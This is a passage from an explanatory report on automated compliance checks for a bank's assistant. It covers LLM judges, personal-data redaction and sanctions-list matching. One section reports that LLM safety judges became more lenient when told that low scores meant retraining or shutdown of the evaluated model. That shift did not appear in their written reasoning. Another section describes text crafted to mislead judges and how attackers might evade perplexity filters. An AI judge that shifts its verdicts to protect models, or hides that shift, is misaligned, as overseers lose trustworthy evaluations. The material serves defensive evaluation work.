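- When the judge received only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 90.8% of errors, compared with 92.7% for the whole source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per answer.
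- Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 and cost half a point of recall.
- Spelling out what counts as an error removed about 3.6 false alarms per answer on average but did not help the judge find more errors.
- Mixing the true source with up to ten irrelevant documents cost 2 to 5 points of recall.

A tempting shortcut is to give the judge a model answer for comparison. On news summaries, this was a mistake:

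| Supplied with the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% |
| The article | 84% | 31% |
| A correct summary by a person | 95% | 85% |
| Both | 93% | 70% |

(The 95% is calculated from the paper's other figures.) When given a correct summary, the judge tended to treat anything missing from it as an error. But on questions with a single right answer, a judge given the model answer did better than one given the source. The bank could therefore use model answers for questions about its transfer fee, but not for "what does the technology fund invest in?", which has many acceptable answers.

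The check doesn't need a large language model. Kumar and colleagues also built one from a small entailment model, which estimates whether one statement follows from another. On 390 answers, it found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for the LLM judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. This result depended heavily on how they combined the model's estimates into a map of claims and evidence. When they only compared claims with source sentences one pair at a time, it found only 64% of the errors, because the model scored claims that contained an error (median 0.986) almost as high as correct ones (0.995). The check also failed on summaries that rephrase their source freely, flagging 92% of the correct ones.

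A reply can match the help page and still break the advice rule, or quote the old price for a fee that went up last month. It makes sense for the bank to run the source check and the advice judge separately, because the source check needs the help pages and the advice judge may do better without them.

### Telling the judge what its verdict will lead to

Developers sometimes explain in a judge's instructions why the task matters. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that changes the verdict, using 1,520 responses, some clearly safe, some borderline, some refusals and some openly harmful. Three judges each labelled all of the same responses safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions, giving 18,240 judgments. One set did not mention consequences. The other three added, respectively, that models with low scores would be retrained, that models with low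 scores would be shut down, and that models with high scores would be released to millions of users.

The judges mostly became more lenient. In the most striking case, a reasoning model from DeepSeek flagged 33.1% of one set of borderline texts under neutral instructions, but 23.3% when told that a high score would mean deployment to millions of users. That is a drop of 9.8 points, or about 15 texts out of 150. The researchers had expected the warning about deployment to make judges stricter.

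The typical effect was much smaller. The paper reports averages of 2.2 to 3.5 points for each judge and type of warning, but the detailed results for its two safety test sets average 0.3 to 2.6 points. These averages also include clearly safe texts, where fewer flags are an improvement. On borderline texts alone, the average drop was 3.6 points. On openly harmful texts, the shifts ranged from 5.3 points more lenient to 2.7 points stricter. Some drops were bigger on a third test set, of general questions, including one of 12.5 points, but they were based on 80 texts or fewer.

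Gupta and colleagues also searched the DeepSeek model's written reasoning for any mention of the consequences and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning will not reveal this bias. They may be right, but the search terms included "consequence" and "production", which should appear by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful text, so the search may have been faulty.

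The remedy is to leave such sentences out, which requires no extra work. The paper suggests this kind of "blind" evaluation but doesn't test it in a working system. Its warnings all concern what happens to the model under evaluation, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a sentence such as "if you block this reply, the customer will have to wait for a member of staff". The bank could run its 200 labelled replies with and without that sentence and compare the recall, although a sample of that size would miss a shift of two or three points.

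### Text written to mislead the judge

A judge reads both its instructions and the text under review as language, so an attacker can write the text to try to influence the verdict. Al Masoud and colleagues classify research on judge security by the judge's role: a target of attacks, a means of attacking something else, a defence, a subject of evaluation, or a tool for evaluating other systems, including scoring red-team results. They divide attacks on judges by timing, into those that tamper with the judge's training or written criteria and those that work through the texts it receives in use.

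Tampering depends mainly on who has access. The survey recommends treating training data, labels and written criteria as security-critical, so the bank should control who can edit the advice rule and rerun its tests after each edit. Against misleading texts, the strongest defence in the survey is a committee of different models. Maloyan and Namiot (2025) found that attacks succeeded 10–19% of the time against seven models voting together, compared with 32–67% against individual defences. However, a committee of seven requires seven model calls for every reply. Screening out text that a language model rates as very improbable needs less computation. Raina and colleagues (2024) reached an F1 of 0.70 to 0.82 with this method, but an adaptive tester could look for natural-sounding wording to evade it.

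### Getting a usable verdict out

Like guard models, LLM judges sometimes fail to give a usable verdict. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 general-purpose language models as judges, using five styles of instruction and 534 examples labelled by one person. The models are now old, and the best, GPT-4o, reached an F1 of 0.96.

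Models gave three kinds of unusable answer. Some broke the requested format. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning on their most complicated examples, several models with up to 32 billion parameters produced a readable verdict only 74–85% of the time. Others made up a label, such as "somewhat similar" when the only options were "similar" and "not similar". And some, particularly Llama 3.3 70B, occasionally refused to assess harmful content at all. Refusals are a problem in a compliance check because the texts that most need a verdict are the most likely not to get one.

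A short structured record with one field for the verdict and another for the explanation worked for most models. The program that reads it should accept only the permitted labels and hold back the reply if it finds anything else. Asking for the explanation before the verdict gave slightly better results, especially with smaller models.

In Biskupski and Kleber's tests, asking the same model to review its first answer lowered F1 for nearly every combination of model and instructions, by about 0.01 for GPT-4o and by more for the smaller models. Across five identical runs, each judge's verdicts agreed at least 95.5% of the time, so a judge that wrongly approves a reply once will usually approve it again.

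## Why do detectors of personal data miss some names and numbers?

The bank's personal-data detector can be wrong about whether a message contains an account number, even though that looks much easier to settle than whether a reply amounts to investment advice. What the detector misses depends largely on how it searches.

### Three ways to search

The oldest design uses patterns (also called regular expressions), such as eight digits in a row. Many harmless numbers have the same shape as private ones, so some detectors add a checksum, an arithmetic test that valid numbers of a given kind always pass. Jathanna (2026), in *SurrogateShield*, describes a program that removes personal data from messages to chatbots, and gives the test for the nine-digit codes of American banks:

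3d₁ + 7d₂ + d₃ + 3d₄ + 7d₅ + d₆ + 3d₇ + 7d₈ + d₉ must be divisible by 10

The number 123456780 gives 150 and passes, while 123456781 gives 151 and fails. About one random nine-digit number in ten passes by chance, so the test removes most false alarms from such numbers. But checksums can also cause misses. If a customer mistypes one digit of her card number, the number fails the card checksum, and the detector leaves the 15 correct digits in the message.

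An entity recogniser labels each word based on the word itself and its neighbours. In "it's Anneke Vos", it should label "Anneke" as the start of a person's name, "Vos" as the continuation and "it's" as neither. It does best on names and sentences that resemble those in its training texts. Some recognisers don't supply a probability with each label. Jathanna used spaCy, an open-source language library. Where spaCy gave no probability, Jathanna assigned a fixed score to each type of entity: 0.88 for a person and 0.70 for a building. Every person's name scored this way gets 0.88, so a threshold can't separate clear names from doubtful ones.

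The third design uses a language model. The model can list the personal data in a text for an ordinary program to find and mask, or it can copy out the whole text with placeholders in place of the personal data, which is how *PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) defines the task. A model that copies a text may also alter other parts of it. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes bc2, a program that uses a language model to redact American police reports. By default, bc2 rejects a copy and tries again if more than about 10% of the characters have changed, apart from the placeholders.

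Suppose the bank's customer writes, "Hi, it's Anneke Vos. Please send £2,000 from 40718263 to Will Mason in Brescova, and ring me on 07700 900417 if the card ending 6021 won't work." The table shows the expected results for each detector design, based on how it works.

| Item | Patterns | Entity recogniser | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anneke Vos | Miss: names have no fixed shape | Probably a find, helped by the capitals and "it's" | Probably a find |
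| 40718263 | Find, if the bank has a pattern for eight digits | Miss: general recognisers have no label for account numbers | Probably a find, perhaps with the wrong label |
| Will Mason | Miss | Probably a find, but less likely in lower case, because both are ordinary words | Probably a find |
| Brescova (an invented town) | Miss | Uncertain: the name is not in the training texts | Probably a find |
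| 07700 900417 | Find | Miss | Probably a find |
| Card ending 6021 | Miss: four digits are too few for a card pattern | Miss | Find, if the instructions cover partial numbers |

The bank can easily fix the first miss. It knows who has logged in, so it can give the detector her name to search for. It can't do that for the builder, whose name it learns only from the message.

Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, combines the first two designs. It uses patterns for numbers and, by default, spaCy for names.

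### Tidy and messy text

Customers don't write like the authors of training texts. Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much this matters for spaCy, Presidio and Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. They filled templates with made-up personal data to produce 100 tidy texts and 560 messy ones. The messy texts represent seven kinds of natural distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data a check was built or tested on and the data it meets in use:

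- run-on text without punctuation;
- chatty, informal wording;
- words with two possible readings, such as a colleague who shares a name with a voice assistant;
- abbreviations and shorthand labels;
- many types of personal data packed together;
- typing errors;
- two languages in one sentence.

The table shows how each system's recall changed from tidy to messy text, with overall F1 in the last row. spaCy alone has no labels for most numbers, so the researchers didn't score it on them.

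| | spaCy | Presidio | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.7% → 95.1% | 96.7% → 95.1% | 73.3% → 77.7% |
| Locations | 72.5% → 45.7% | 72.5% → 45.7% | 93.8% → 47.1% |
| Email addresses | – | 100% → 95.2% | 100% → 93.8% |
| Phone numbers | – | 80.0% → 76.3% | 100% → 100% |
| US social security numbers | – | 100% → 100% | 100% → 92.2% |
| Card numbers | – | 90.0% → 70.0% | 100% → 54.3% |
| Overall F1 | 0.755 → 0.691 | 0.818 → 0.762 | 0.921 → 0.848 |

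Zafar and Nowaczyk contrast these results with the F1 scores above 0.9 that developers report on standard benchmarks, which consist mostly of edited news and reference text. Messy writing explains only part of that gap, because spaCy and Presidio scored well below 0.9 even on the tidy texts and only about 0.06 lower on the messy ones.

The collapse on locations is probably exaggerated. The software that filled the templates made up towns such as "Salaston", whereas real customers mostly live in towns that appear in training texts. Qwen also often treated a town as part of a longer address, which the researchers counted as a missed location, though the bank's program would have masked the whole address. Similarly, Qwen found many of the card numbers counted as missed but labelled them "social security number". Zafar and Nowaczyk warn that an organisation using Qwen would leave 21.3% of personal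 data unredacted, but that figure is too high for one that masks every type in the same way. The wrong labels would matter if the bank had a special rule for card numbers.

Their scoring is also too generous because it counts any overlap as a find, so a system gets full credit even if it masks a first name and leaves the surname visible.

Other failures would expose personal data however the tools were scored. Presidio's patterns missed email addresses written out in words and phone numbers with extensions. In 14 of the 560 messy texts, Qwen's answer was so badly formatted that the program could not read it and masked nothing. A system that lets messages through when a check fails would send these on unmasked. On the texts with typing errors, though, Qwen did much better than the others, with an F1 of 0.869 against 0.659 for Presidio and 0.522 for spaCy.

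### A total miss behind a good average

*Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared four detector designs on 100 invented résumés: patterns alone, Presidio, a hybrid that uses Presidio only for names, and a faster hybrid that uses spaCy directly for names. Each résumé contained nine scored pieces of personal data and six business terms, such as skills and employers, that the detector should leave alone.

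A detector that used only patterns and the applicant's name, supplied in advance, found 800 of the 900 pieces of personal data, a recall of 88.9%. All 100 misses were names of people giving references. The table compares this detector with an imaginary one that has the same recall but misses items at random.

| | Patterns alone | Misses spread at random |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, names of referees | 0% | 88.9% |
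| Recall, each of the other eight types | 100% | 88.9% |
| Overall recall | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Résumés with no personal data left | 0 of 100 | about 35 of 100 |

Overall recall also depends on how many easy items the test contains. If each résumé had listed nine more phone numbers and the patterns had found them all, recall would have been 94.4%, but the same 100 names would still have been exposed.

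The other three designs found all 900 pieces, and all four kept every business term. The fast hybrid took about 13 milliseconds on a typical résumé, compared with nine seconds for a typical call to the language model. The referees in the test came from a list of five names, so the perfect scores show only that spaCy can find those five names in one fixed layout. The team had noticed that spaCy mistook the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person, and had added a list of words for the detectors to ignore. Without that list, the three designs that use spaCy would have masked the term. Yashwant and colleagues expect all four designs to miss some personal data in real text.

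Walia and colleagues tested detectors on 1,067 real police reports from 88 American jurisdictions. Presidio missed at least one name in 71.3% of the reports, and Privacy Filter, a small recogniser from OpenAI, did so in 66.6%. Their own tool, bc2, missed at least one name in only 2.1%, but they had improved it by studying its errors on the same reports, so its miss rate would probably be higher on new ones.

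Counting whole reports is a strict test because one missed name fails the report. A detector that finds 97% of names will miss at least one in about 60% of reports that contain 30 names, assuming the misses are independent. Presidio's recall per name could therefore be much better than 71.3% suggests. But the count of failed reports is more useful to a bank that promises to remove every name before a message leaves its systems.

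Detectors show similar gaps on other benchmarks. In *PIIBench* (2026), Presidio had the best overall F1, at only 0.1385, but found none of the 23 card numbers, even though it has a pattern for them. The numbers may have been made up without valid checksums, in which case Presidio was right to reject them and the error is in the benchmark.

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. It sorted the personal data by sensitivity, with health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth in the most sensitive group. Presidio's recall was 23% on the least sensitive group and 7% on the most sensitive, probably because it has no labels for categories such as religion. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 74% and 77% of the most sensitive group. Presidio also found only 2% of partial identifiers, such as initials or the last four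 digits of a number, while the two language models found 78% and 84%. The language models may do less well on real text, because the synthetic records tend to state details such as religion and health in plain words.

### Names from different communities

A detector can also have good recall on names overall but poor recall on some people's names. *Behind the Mask* (2022) tested Amazon's and Google's commercial services and Presidio on names from several datasets. The table shows the share of names each detector missed in two of the datasets.

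| Dataset and group | Amazon | Google | Presidio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York: Asian or Pacific Islander | 21.3% | 43.6% | 22.0% |
| New York: Black | 28.9% | 56.3% | 32.6% |
| New York: Hispanic | 20.1% | 34.2% | 21.2% |
| New York: White | 26.9% | 29.2% | 25.9% |
| Second dataset: Asian or Pacific Islander | 38.2% | 51.2% | 29.2% |
| Second dataset: White | 25.3% | 18.6% | 25.8% |

In both datasets, Google's service missed White people's names less often than those of any other group. The other two services missed fewer Asian than White names in the New York dataset, but more in the second. The services may have changed a lot since 2022, and American racial categories are only a rough guide to the language a name comes from.

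*In the Name of Fairness* (2023), a study of tools that remove names from medical records, suggests that rarity only partly explains why detectors miss some names. Most of the tools did worse on less popular names, which appear less often in training texts. But on average, the tools still found the least popular names associated with White people more often than the more popular names associated with Asian people.

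Some kinds of name are also harder to detect. OpenAI warns in its *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) that the filter may miss uncommon names, initials, names with many honorifics and names that follow regional conventions. Vats and colleagues' benchmark records failed a check of whether the labels split names correctly into their parts. The labels were least reliable for names with patronymics (names taken from the father's), compound surnames or an unusual order, so it is hard to measure how well detectors handle the parts of those names.

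Detectors can miss even names written in a common English form. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) audited a working tool that removes identifiers from CVs before scoring them. A middle initial made the tool miss the entire name, because the initial failed its test for whether a name continued. After a fix, the tool removed 96.6% of surnames and every email address across 300 CVs, but only 87.9% of phone numbers.

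The bank could check for such gaps by putting names from its own customer list into ordinary messages and computing recall for each group of names. A test on five or ten familiar surnames would not reveal these gaps.

### Removing too much

Over-redaction is a kind of false alarm in which the detector removes text that should have stayed. If the bank's detector mistakes the first word of "Will my payment arrive today?" for a person's name, the assistant can probably still work out the question. But if it masks the name of a fund that is named after its founder, the assistant can't tell which fund the customer means.

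A detector can have perfect recall and still redact too much. On Zafar and Nowaczyk's messy texts, Presidio found every date of birth, but only 49.2% of its alerts for this type were correct because it also labelled many ordinary numbers as dates.

*GLiNER2-PII* (2026), which introduces a rival recogniser, reports that Privacy Filter found 64–67% of the personal data in legal and medical texts, with a precision of only 25–27%. The test required exact boundaries, so a name marked with one word too many counted as both a miss and a false alarm. The low precision therefore doesn't mean that three-quarters of the removals were harmless text. In Vats and colleagues' test, Privacy Filter's F1 rose from 0.171 with exact boundaries to 0.512 when any overlap counted.

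Many benchmarks measure over-redaction badly because their texts are full of personal data, whereas most real messages contain little. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing detectors' recall when each has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on a collection of chatbot conversations, so a detector can't rank higher simply by flagging more. A bank could use Yashwant and colleagues' simpler measure by listing the fund names, branch names and banking terms that its assistant needs and counting how many remain after redaction.

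The choice of replacement also affects how much the assistant can do with a redacted message. Yashwant and colleagues number their placeholders so that the model can tell different people in a text apart. Jathanna substitutes realistic fake values, which kept messages closer to the originals on an automatic similarity score (94.85%, against 81.59% for placeholders). That score doesn't measure whether the answers improve, and fake values are risky for a bank. If the program fails to restore the real account number before a payment, a placeholder will cause an obvious error, but a realistic fake could send money to or from the wrong account.

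### When context decides what is private

A phone number in a medical record is more private than the same number in a public directory, but the tests described so far expect a detector to find it in both. *REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) is a test based on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of "contextual integrity", which holds that whether it is acceptable to share information depends on who holds it, why, and under what expectations.

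The test contains 200 documents, about half of them based on real ones. The researchers labelled some items "mandatory", meaning that a detector should always remove them, and others "contextual", meaning that the answer depends on circumstances the document doesn't settle. They then scored each detector:

R-Score = mandatory items covered ÷ (all mandatory items + penalties for partly removed contextual items + penalties for harmless text removed)

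A detector that masks three of four mandatory items and one harmless word scores 3 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.6. Its score is usually the same whether it masks a contextual item completely or leaves it alone.

Small recognisers beat small language models on this test. The best traditional recogniser and Privacy Filter both scored 0.58, and the best small language model trained for extracting or redacting data scored 0.45. The largest general models averaged 0.71. One likely reason is that a recogniser labels words directly in the text, while a language model has to write an answer that a program then matches to the text. Large models did better when they edited the document with a file-editing tool than when they answered freely.

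Recognisers may not be the better design at every size. On a subset of 48 documents, a 20-billion-parameter language model trained to extract entities scored 0.60, about the same as the 0.59 scored by the best traditional recogniser, which has only 434 million parameters. The recogniser would need far less computing power, however, which matters if the bank wants to scan every message on its own machines.

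The scores are also a poor measure of how well any model judges context, because the formula mostly ignores contextual items. The researchers had a good reason for that choice, because people disagree about which contextual items to remove. When 85 people redacted parts of the same documents, they removed 89.4% of the mandatory items and left 94.1% of the harmless text alone, but removed only 47.7% of the contextual items. Some people removed nearly all of the contextual items and others hardly any. If the bank tells its detector to remove "anything private", it leaves this disputed decision to the software. It would do better to decide for itself whether, for example, a customer's employer should stay in the message.

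### What can still identify a person

A message can still reveal who wrote it after a detector has found every identifier. Suppose the detector masks a customer's name, account number and phone number, but leaves "I'm the only vet in the village and I turn 62 on 3 March". Anyone who knows the area could work out who wrote it. Jathanna cites the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of the US population. *SurrogateShield* therefore looks for ten such risky combinations and replaces all the details involved. But a fixed list can't include every telling detail, and it would miss the only vet in a village.

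Walia and colleagues measured a similar problem in police reports. California requires prosecutors to decide on charges without seeing the suspect's race, so software removes names, skin colour and explicit mentions of race from the reports. The researchers had a language model rate the clues to race in 1,445 reports, then used the ratings to predict whether the suspect was recorded as non-White. They left out some of the ratings to imitate perfect redaction. Each score below is the chance that the prediction ranks a non-White suspect's report above a White suspect's report from the same county, so guessing would score 0.5.

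| Clues available | Score |
|---|---|
| Full report | 0.821 |
| After removing what the law requires | 0.702 |
| After also removing locations, hairstyle, and hair and eye colour | 0.627 |
| Only the county's population, the alleged offence and basic features of the text | 0.529 |

Software that complied perfectly with the law would therefore still leave in a good deal of information about race. Removing locations and more physical details helps, but it can make the text less useful. Yashwant and colleagues left the applicant's city and employer in each résumé because the language model needed them to write a profile. For each such detail, the bank has to decide whether the assistant's need for it justifies the risk of identifying the customer.

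## How reliable are checks of names against sanctions lists?

Before the bank pays the builder, it has to decide whether he is on a sanctions list. Researchers call this entity matching, which means deciding whether two records refer to the same person, firm or thing. Finding his name is easy because the payment instruction has a field for it. Matching it to the list is harder because one person's name can be spelled several ways, and several people can have the same name.

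### From a name to an alert

A typical system works in six steps:

1. Normalise the name. The program puts the payee's name and the listed names into one form, usually lower case without accents or punctuation.
2. Find candidates. A detailed comparison with every entry would take too long, so an index picks out entries that share something with the name, such as groups of letters.
3. Score how similar the payee's name is to each candidate's.
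4. Compare dates of birth, places, nationalities and identity numbers, if both records have them.
5. Raise an alert if the result is above the threshold.
6. Clear or confirm the alert. A first analyst ("level 1") compares the two records and either closes the alert or passes it to an investigator ("level 2").

The fourth step can come before or after the alert. *Tuning the matching algorithm*, a guide from OpenSanctions, which runs an open database of sanctioned people and politicians, recommends a method that lowers a name's score if the dates or countries differ. Other systems raise alerts on names alone and leave the analyst to compare the dates. Either way, the comparison needs data. The bank knows its customers' dates of birth, but it may know only the builder's name and town.

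Misses in the second step are the hardest to notice, because if the index doesn't pick out the right entry, the system never scores it and no analyst sees it.

### Scoring two spellings

A simple way to compare names is to count the single-letter changes (insertions, deletions and substitutions) needed to turn one into the other. This count is the Levenshtein distance, and dividing it by the length of the longer name gives a similarity score:

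similarity = 1 − (changes ÷ length of the longer name)

Suppose the sanctions list includes a man named Aleksei Verokhov (an invented example), and a customer wants to pay "Alexey Verohov". Both are ordinary English spellings of the same Russian name. Turning the first into the second takes four changes: replace k with x, delete s, replace i with y, and delete the k in the surname. The longer name has 16 characters, including the space, so the similarity is 1 − 4/16 = 75%. The table compares him with two strangers, using a similarity threshold of 80%.

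| Payee | Who he is | Changes | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexey Verohov | the listed man | 4 | 75% | no alert |
| Aleksei Verokhin | a stranger with a similar surname | 2 | 87.5% | false alarm |
| Aleksei Verokhov | a stranger with the same name | 0 | 100% | false alarm |

The threshold misses the listed man, the only payee it should catch, and flags the other two. The system would flag all three if the threshold were lowered to 70%, while raising it to 90% would stop it flagging Verokhin but still miss the listed man.

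Better normalisation helps more than a new threshold. If the program first treats "ks" as "x" and "kh" as "h", the listed man's two spellings differ by one letter in 14 and score 93%, while Verokhin scores 86%. A threshold of 90% then catches the listed man and clears Verokhin. But no spelling rule can clear the namesake, because his name is exactly the one on the list. The bank needs a date of birth or an identity number to tell him from the listed man.

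Other measures allow for different kinds of variation between names. Jaro-Winkler gives more weight to the start of a name, Soundex compares how names sound, and "token sort" puts the words in alphabetical order first so that a reversed name still matches. The search tool on the website of the US Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), combines Jaro-Winkler and Soundex, according to OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool*. OFAC (2014) declines to recommend a threshold for the tool and tells users to set their own according to their risks. OpenSanctions sets a default of 0.7 for its own method and suggests 0.8 or 0.85 for users who want fewer false alarms. Users can't simply apply one method's threshold to another, because the same pair of names can score quite differently on each.

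### A missed spelling at Bank of Scotland

In February 2023, a person under UK sanctions used a British passport to open an account at Halifax, part of Bank of Scotland, and the bank's sanctions screening raised no alert. Compared with the name on the sanctions list, the name on the passport had one changed letter and one extra letter in the forename, no middle name, and one changed letter in the surname. The letter changes are common in English versions of Russian names, according to *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), a notice from the UK Treasury's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation.

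A separate check for politicians and other prominent people did raise an alert, because it used a commercial list that included the passport spelling. The bank had no such list for sanctions. A reviewer then established that the customer was under sanctions, but wrongly concluded that the UK, like the EU, had since removed the person from its list. The account stayed open for another four days and received £75,000. In all, the bank processed 24 payments worth £77,383, and OFSI fined it £160,000.

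Software missed the name and a person then cleared the customer, so the case supports neither side in the argument over who should review alerts. OFSI also criticised the bank's procedures, which did not explicitly tell staff doing that check to pass every possible sanctions link to the sanctions team. OFSI's later advice, *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026), recommends asking whether a screening system can handle spelling and transliteration variants, and making sure staff know when to escalate and to whom.

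### OpenSanctions Pairs

Banks rarely publish how often their systems miss a name. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) provides a public test built from OpenSanctions records. It contains 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources, and a matcher has to decide whether the two records in each pair describe the same person, company or other entity.

An index picked out pairs of records that shared details such as parts of a name or a passport number. OpenSanctions' analysts then compared the records, sometimes using other public sources, and labelled about two-thirds of the pairs. Software labelled the rest. For example, when an analyst merges two records of a politician, the software also merges the records that link each one to the same political post. All of these automatic pairs are matches, which brings the share of matches in the whole set to 76.9%.

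The researchers tested an older OpenSanctions matcher, which they call rule-based, and a range of language models on samples of the pairs. The matcher combines 18 measures of similarity in names, dates and identifiers. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Matcher | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "same" every time | 76.9 | 100 | 87.0 |
| Older OpenSanctions matcher | 84.5 | 99.4 | 91.3 |
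| GPT-4o | 98.8 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 96.2 | 99.3 | 97.8 |
| The same model, with optimised instructions | 98.6 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 95.5 |

The language models were more precise than the older matcher. The older matcher missed fewer true matches than GPT-4o, but it wrongly matched about 60% of the pairs that were different. It gave a score of 0.98 to one such pair, two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who had the same name but different identity numbers and different fathers.

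F1 can mislead a bank that cares most about missed matches. Optimising the DeepSeek model's instructions raised its F1 but also raised the share of true matches it missed from 0.7% to 2.1%, so such a bank might well prefer the original instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best precision in the table but missed about one match in 13. Most of the models' errors came from failing to recognise names across different scripts or from treating a small discrepancy, such as a date one day off, as proof of a different person.

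The automatic pairs also raise some matchers' F1 more than others', because a matcher that tends to answer "same" gains more from pairs that are certain to match. Smith and colleagues argue instead that these pairs raise every F1 equally. If the older matcher and GPT-4o both got all the automatic pairs right, their F1 on the analysts' pairs alone would be about 86% and 98% respectively, a wider gap than the published one. OpenSanctions has since replaced the older matcher, so the comparison doesn't show how language models would do against its current rules.

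The 99% recall covers only pairs that the index had already found. The test can't count people whom an index misses, so a bank using GPT-4o might catch fewer than 99% of sanctioned people. Only 3.8% of the pairs have one name in the Latin script and the other in a different script. Smith and colleagues also didn't test the speed of live screening or deliberate attempts to evade it, so the scores describe records with ordinary variation and mistakes.

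Results on company names support the same conclusion, but the data are weaker. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a study by two Federal Reserve staff members, compared language models with string-similarity measures on 260 organisation names and 429 addresses, but no names of people. On average, the larger models raised 92% fewer false alarms than the best string method and found 11% more matches. But GPT-4o wrote the variants, and some of the labels are debatable. For example, "NVC International" is labelled as a different organisation from "NPC International", although the one-letter difference could equally be a typing error, and a bank would probably want an alert.

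### Can a language model clear the alerts?

Listed people are so rare among a bank's customers that nearly all alerts are false, and level-1 analysts spend most of their time closing them. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026), who works for a Turkish bank, tested whether language models that a bank can run on its own computers could do this work. Huyut pre-registered the hypotheses and the criteria for success before running any model on the study data.

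The watch list had 7,103 entries for people under UK or EU sanctions. Huyut generated 12,200 artificial customers, of whom 1,200 were listed people. Their names appeared exactly as listed, as a known alias, in a Turkish spelling of an Arabic name (Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman), in a Turkish spelling of a Cyrillic name, with words missing or in a different order, or with typing errors. Half of the listed people had dates of birth that matched the list, and half had dates with small discrepancies, such as a swapped day and month. The other 11,000 customers included people who shared a listed person's name but were born at least five years earlier or later, people with a listed person's date of birth but a different, similar-looking surname, and a general population.

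A string-similarity search raised the alerts. Three models then applied a 291-word policy that let them clear an alert only if the dates of birth truly conflicted or the names were really different. Small date discrepancies and spelling variants were not grounds for clearing. For comparison, a simple program cleared an alert only when the dates conflicted.

| Hypothesis | Registered result | Without the faulty records |
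|---|---|---|
| Each model's miss rate is less than 2 points above the date rule's | met by all three | met by none |
| Each model sends fewer innocent customers to level 2 than the date rule | met by all three | unaffected |
| The search finds fewer Turkish spellings than exact names, and a second search method helps | met | unaffected |
| With the second search method, each model sends on more listed people than the date rule | met by all three | met by none |
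| Small date discrepancies cause more false clearances | met by one | met by one |
| Each model judges the dates correctly in over 95% of alerts | met by all three | unaffected |

The faulty records belonged to 21 of the listed customers. The program that generated small date discrepancies had given these customers birthdays that conflicted with the list, such as the 18th instead of the 30th. The date rule correctly cleared them under the policy, but the test counted each clearance as a miss. The models sent nearly all of them to level 2, against the policy, and the test counted those decisions as correct. Huyut discovered the fault after the analysis because the results showed the date rule missing customers, which should not have happened, and published both sets of results.

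The models therefore met the safety criterion only because of a mistake in the data. Without the faulty records, the date rule missed nobody, and the models' estimated miss rates were 1.6 to 2.2 points higher than the rule's. The upper ends of the confidence intervals ranged from 2.5 to 3.2 points, all above the 2-point limit. The first column of the table below excludes the faulty records.

| Method | Listed people wrongly cleared (of 1,097) | Innocent customers sent to level 2 (of 1,653) |
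|---|---|---|
| No clearing | 0 | 1,653 |
| Date rule | 0 | 298 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 206 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 24 | 86 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 7 |

Both columns overstate what a bank could expect. The date rule had a perfect record because, apart from the faulty records, the test included no listed customer with a conflicting date of birth. A real list can contain a wrong date, and the rule would then clear someone who is actually sanctioned. The models' extra savings over the rule came from unlisted customers who had a listed person's exact date of birth and a similar name. Few real customers have both, so a bank that already compares dates would probably save less. If the bank doesn't know a payee's date of birth, as with the builder, the date rule can't clear anyone. Judging the names might then save much more, but Huyut did not test such cases.

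The search missed more listed people than any of the models did. It raised no alert for 83 of the 1,200, and 62 of those were among the 200 people with Turkish spellings of Arabic names. The second search method used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to names so that similar names get similar numbers, even across scripts. It increased recall from 69% to 74% for Turkish spellings of Arabic names and from 90.5% to 96% for Turkish spellings of Cyrillic names. A bank with many Turkish customers should probably improve its search before it automates anything else.

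### A clearance as a false pass

A model that clears alerts is itself a check, because it decides whether a payment may go ahead. If it wrongly approves a payment to a listed person, it suppresses a correct alert. Such mistakes are easy to overlook, because a count of alerts would still show the search working properly. A clearing step can lower the recall of the whole system but cannot raise it, because it reviews only the alerts that the search produced.

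Banks often keep a list of people who resemble a sanctioned person but whom staff have investigated and cleared. The software then stops raising alerts about them, so one clearance can suppress many later alerts. OFAC's *False Hit Lists Guidance* (2015) calls this practice common and legitimate but warns that the lists need regular review. Suppose an analyst correctly clears the builder in March, and in June the government adds him to the sanctions list under the same name. The software will not raise an alert about him unless it treats the new entry as a reason for one. OFAC also recommends a review after changes to a customer's details, such as an address or date of birth.

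If a model makes the first decision, the bank could apply each of the model's clearances to one payment only, and let only a person add names to the permanent list of cleared people. This would save less time, but one mistake by the model would no longer suppress every later alert about the same person.

### Clearing by software or by people

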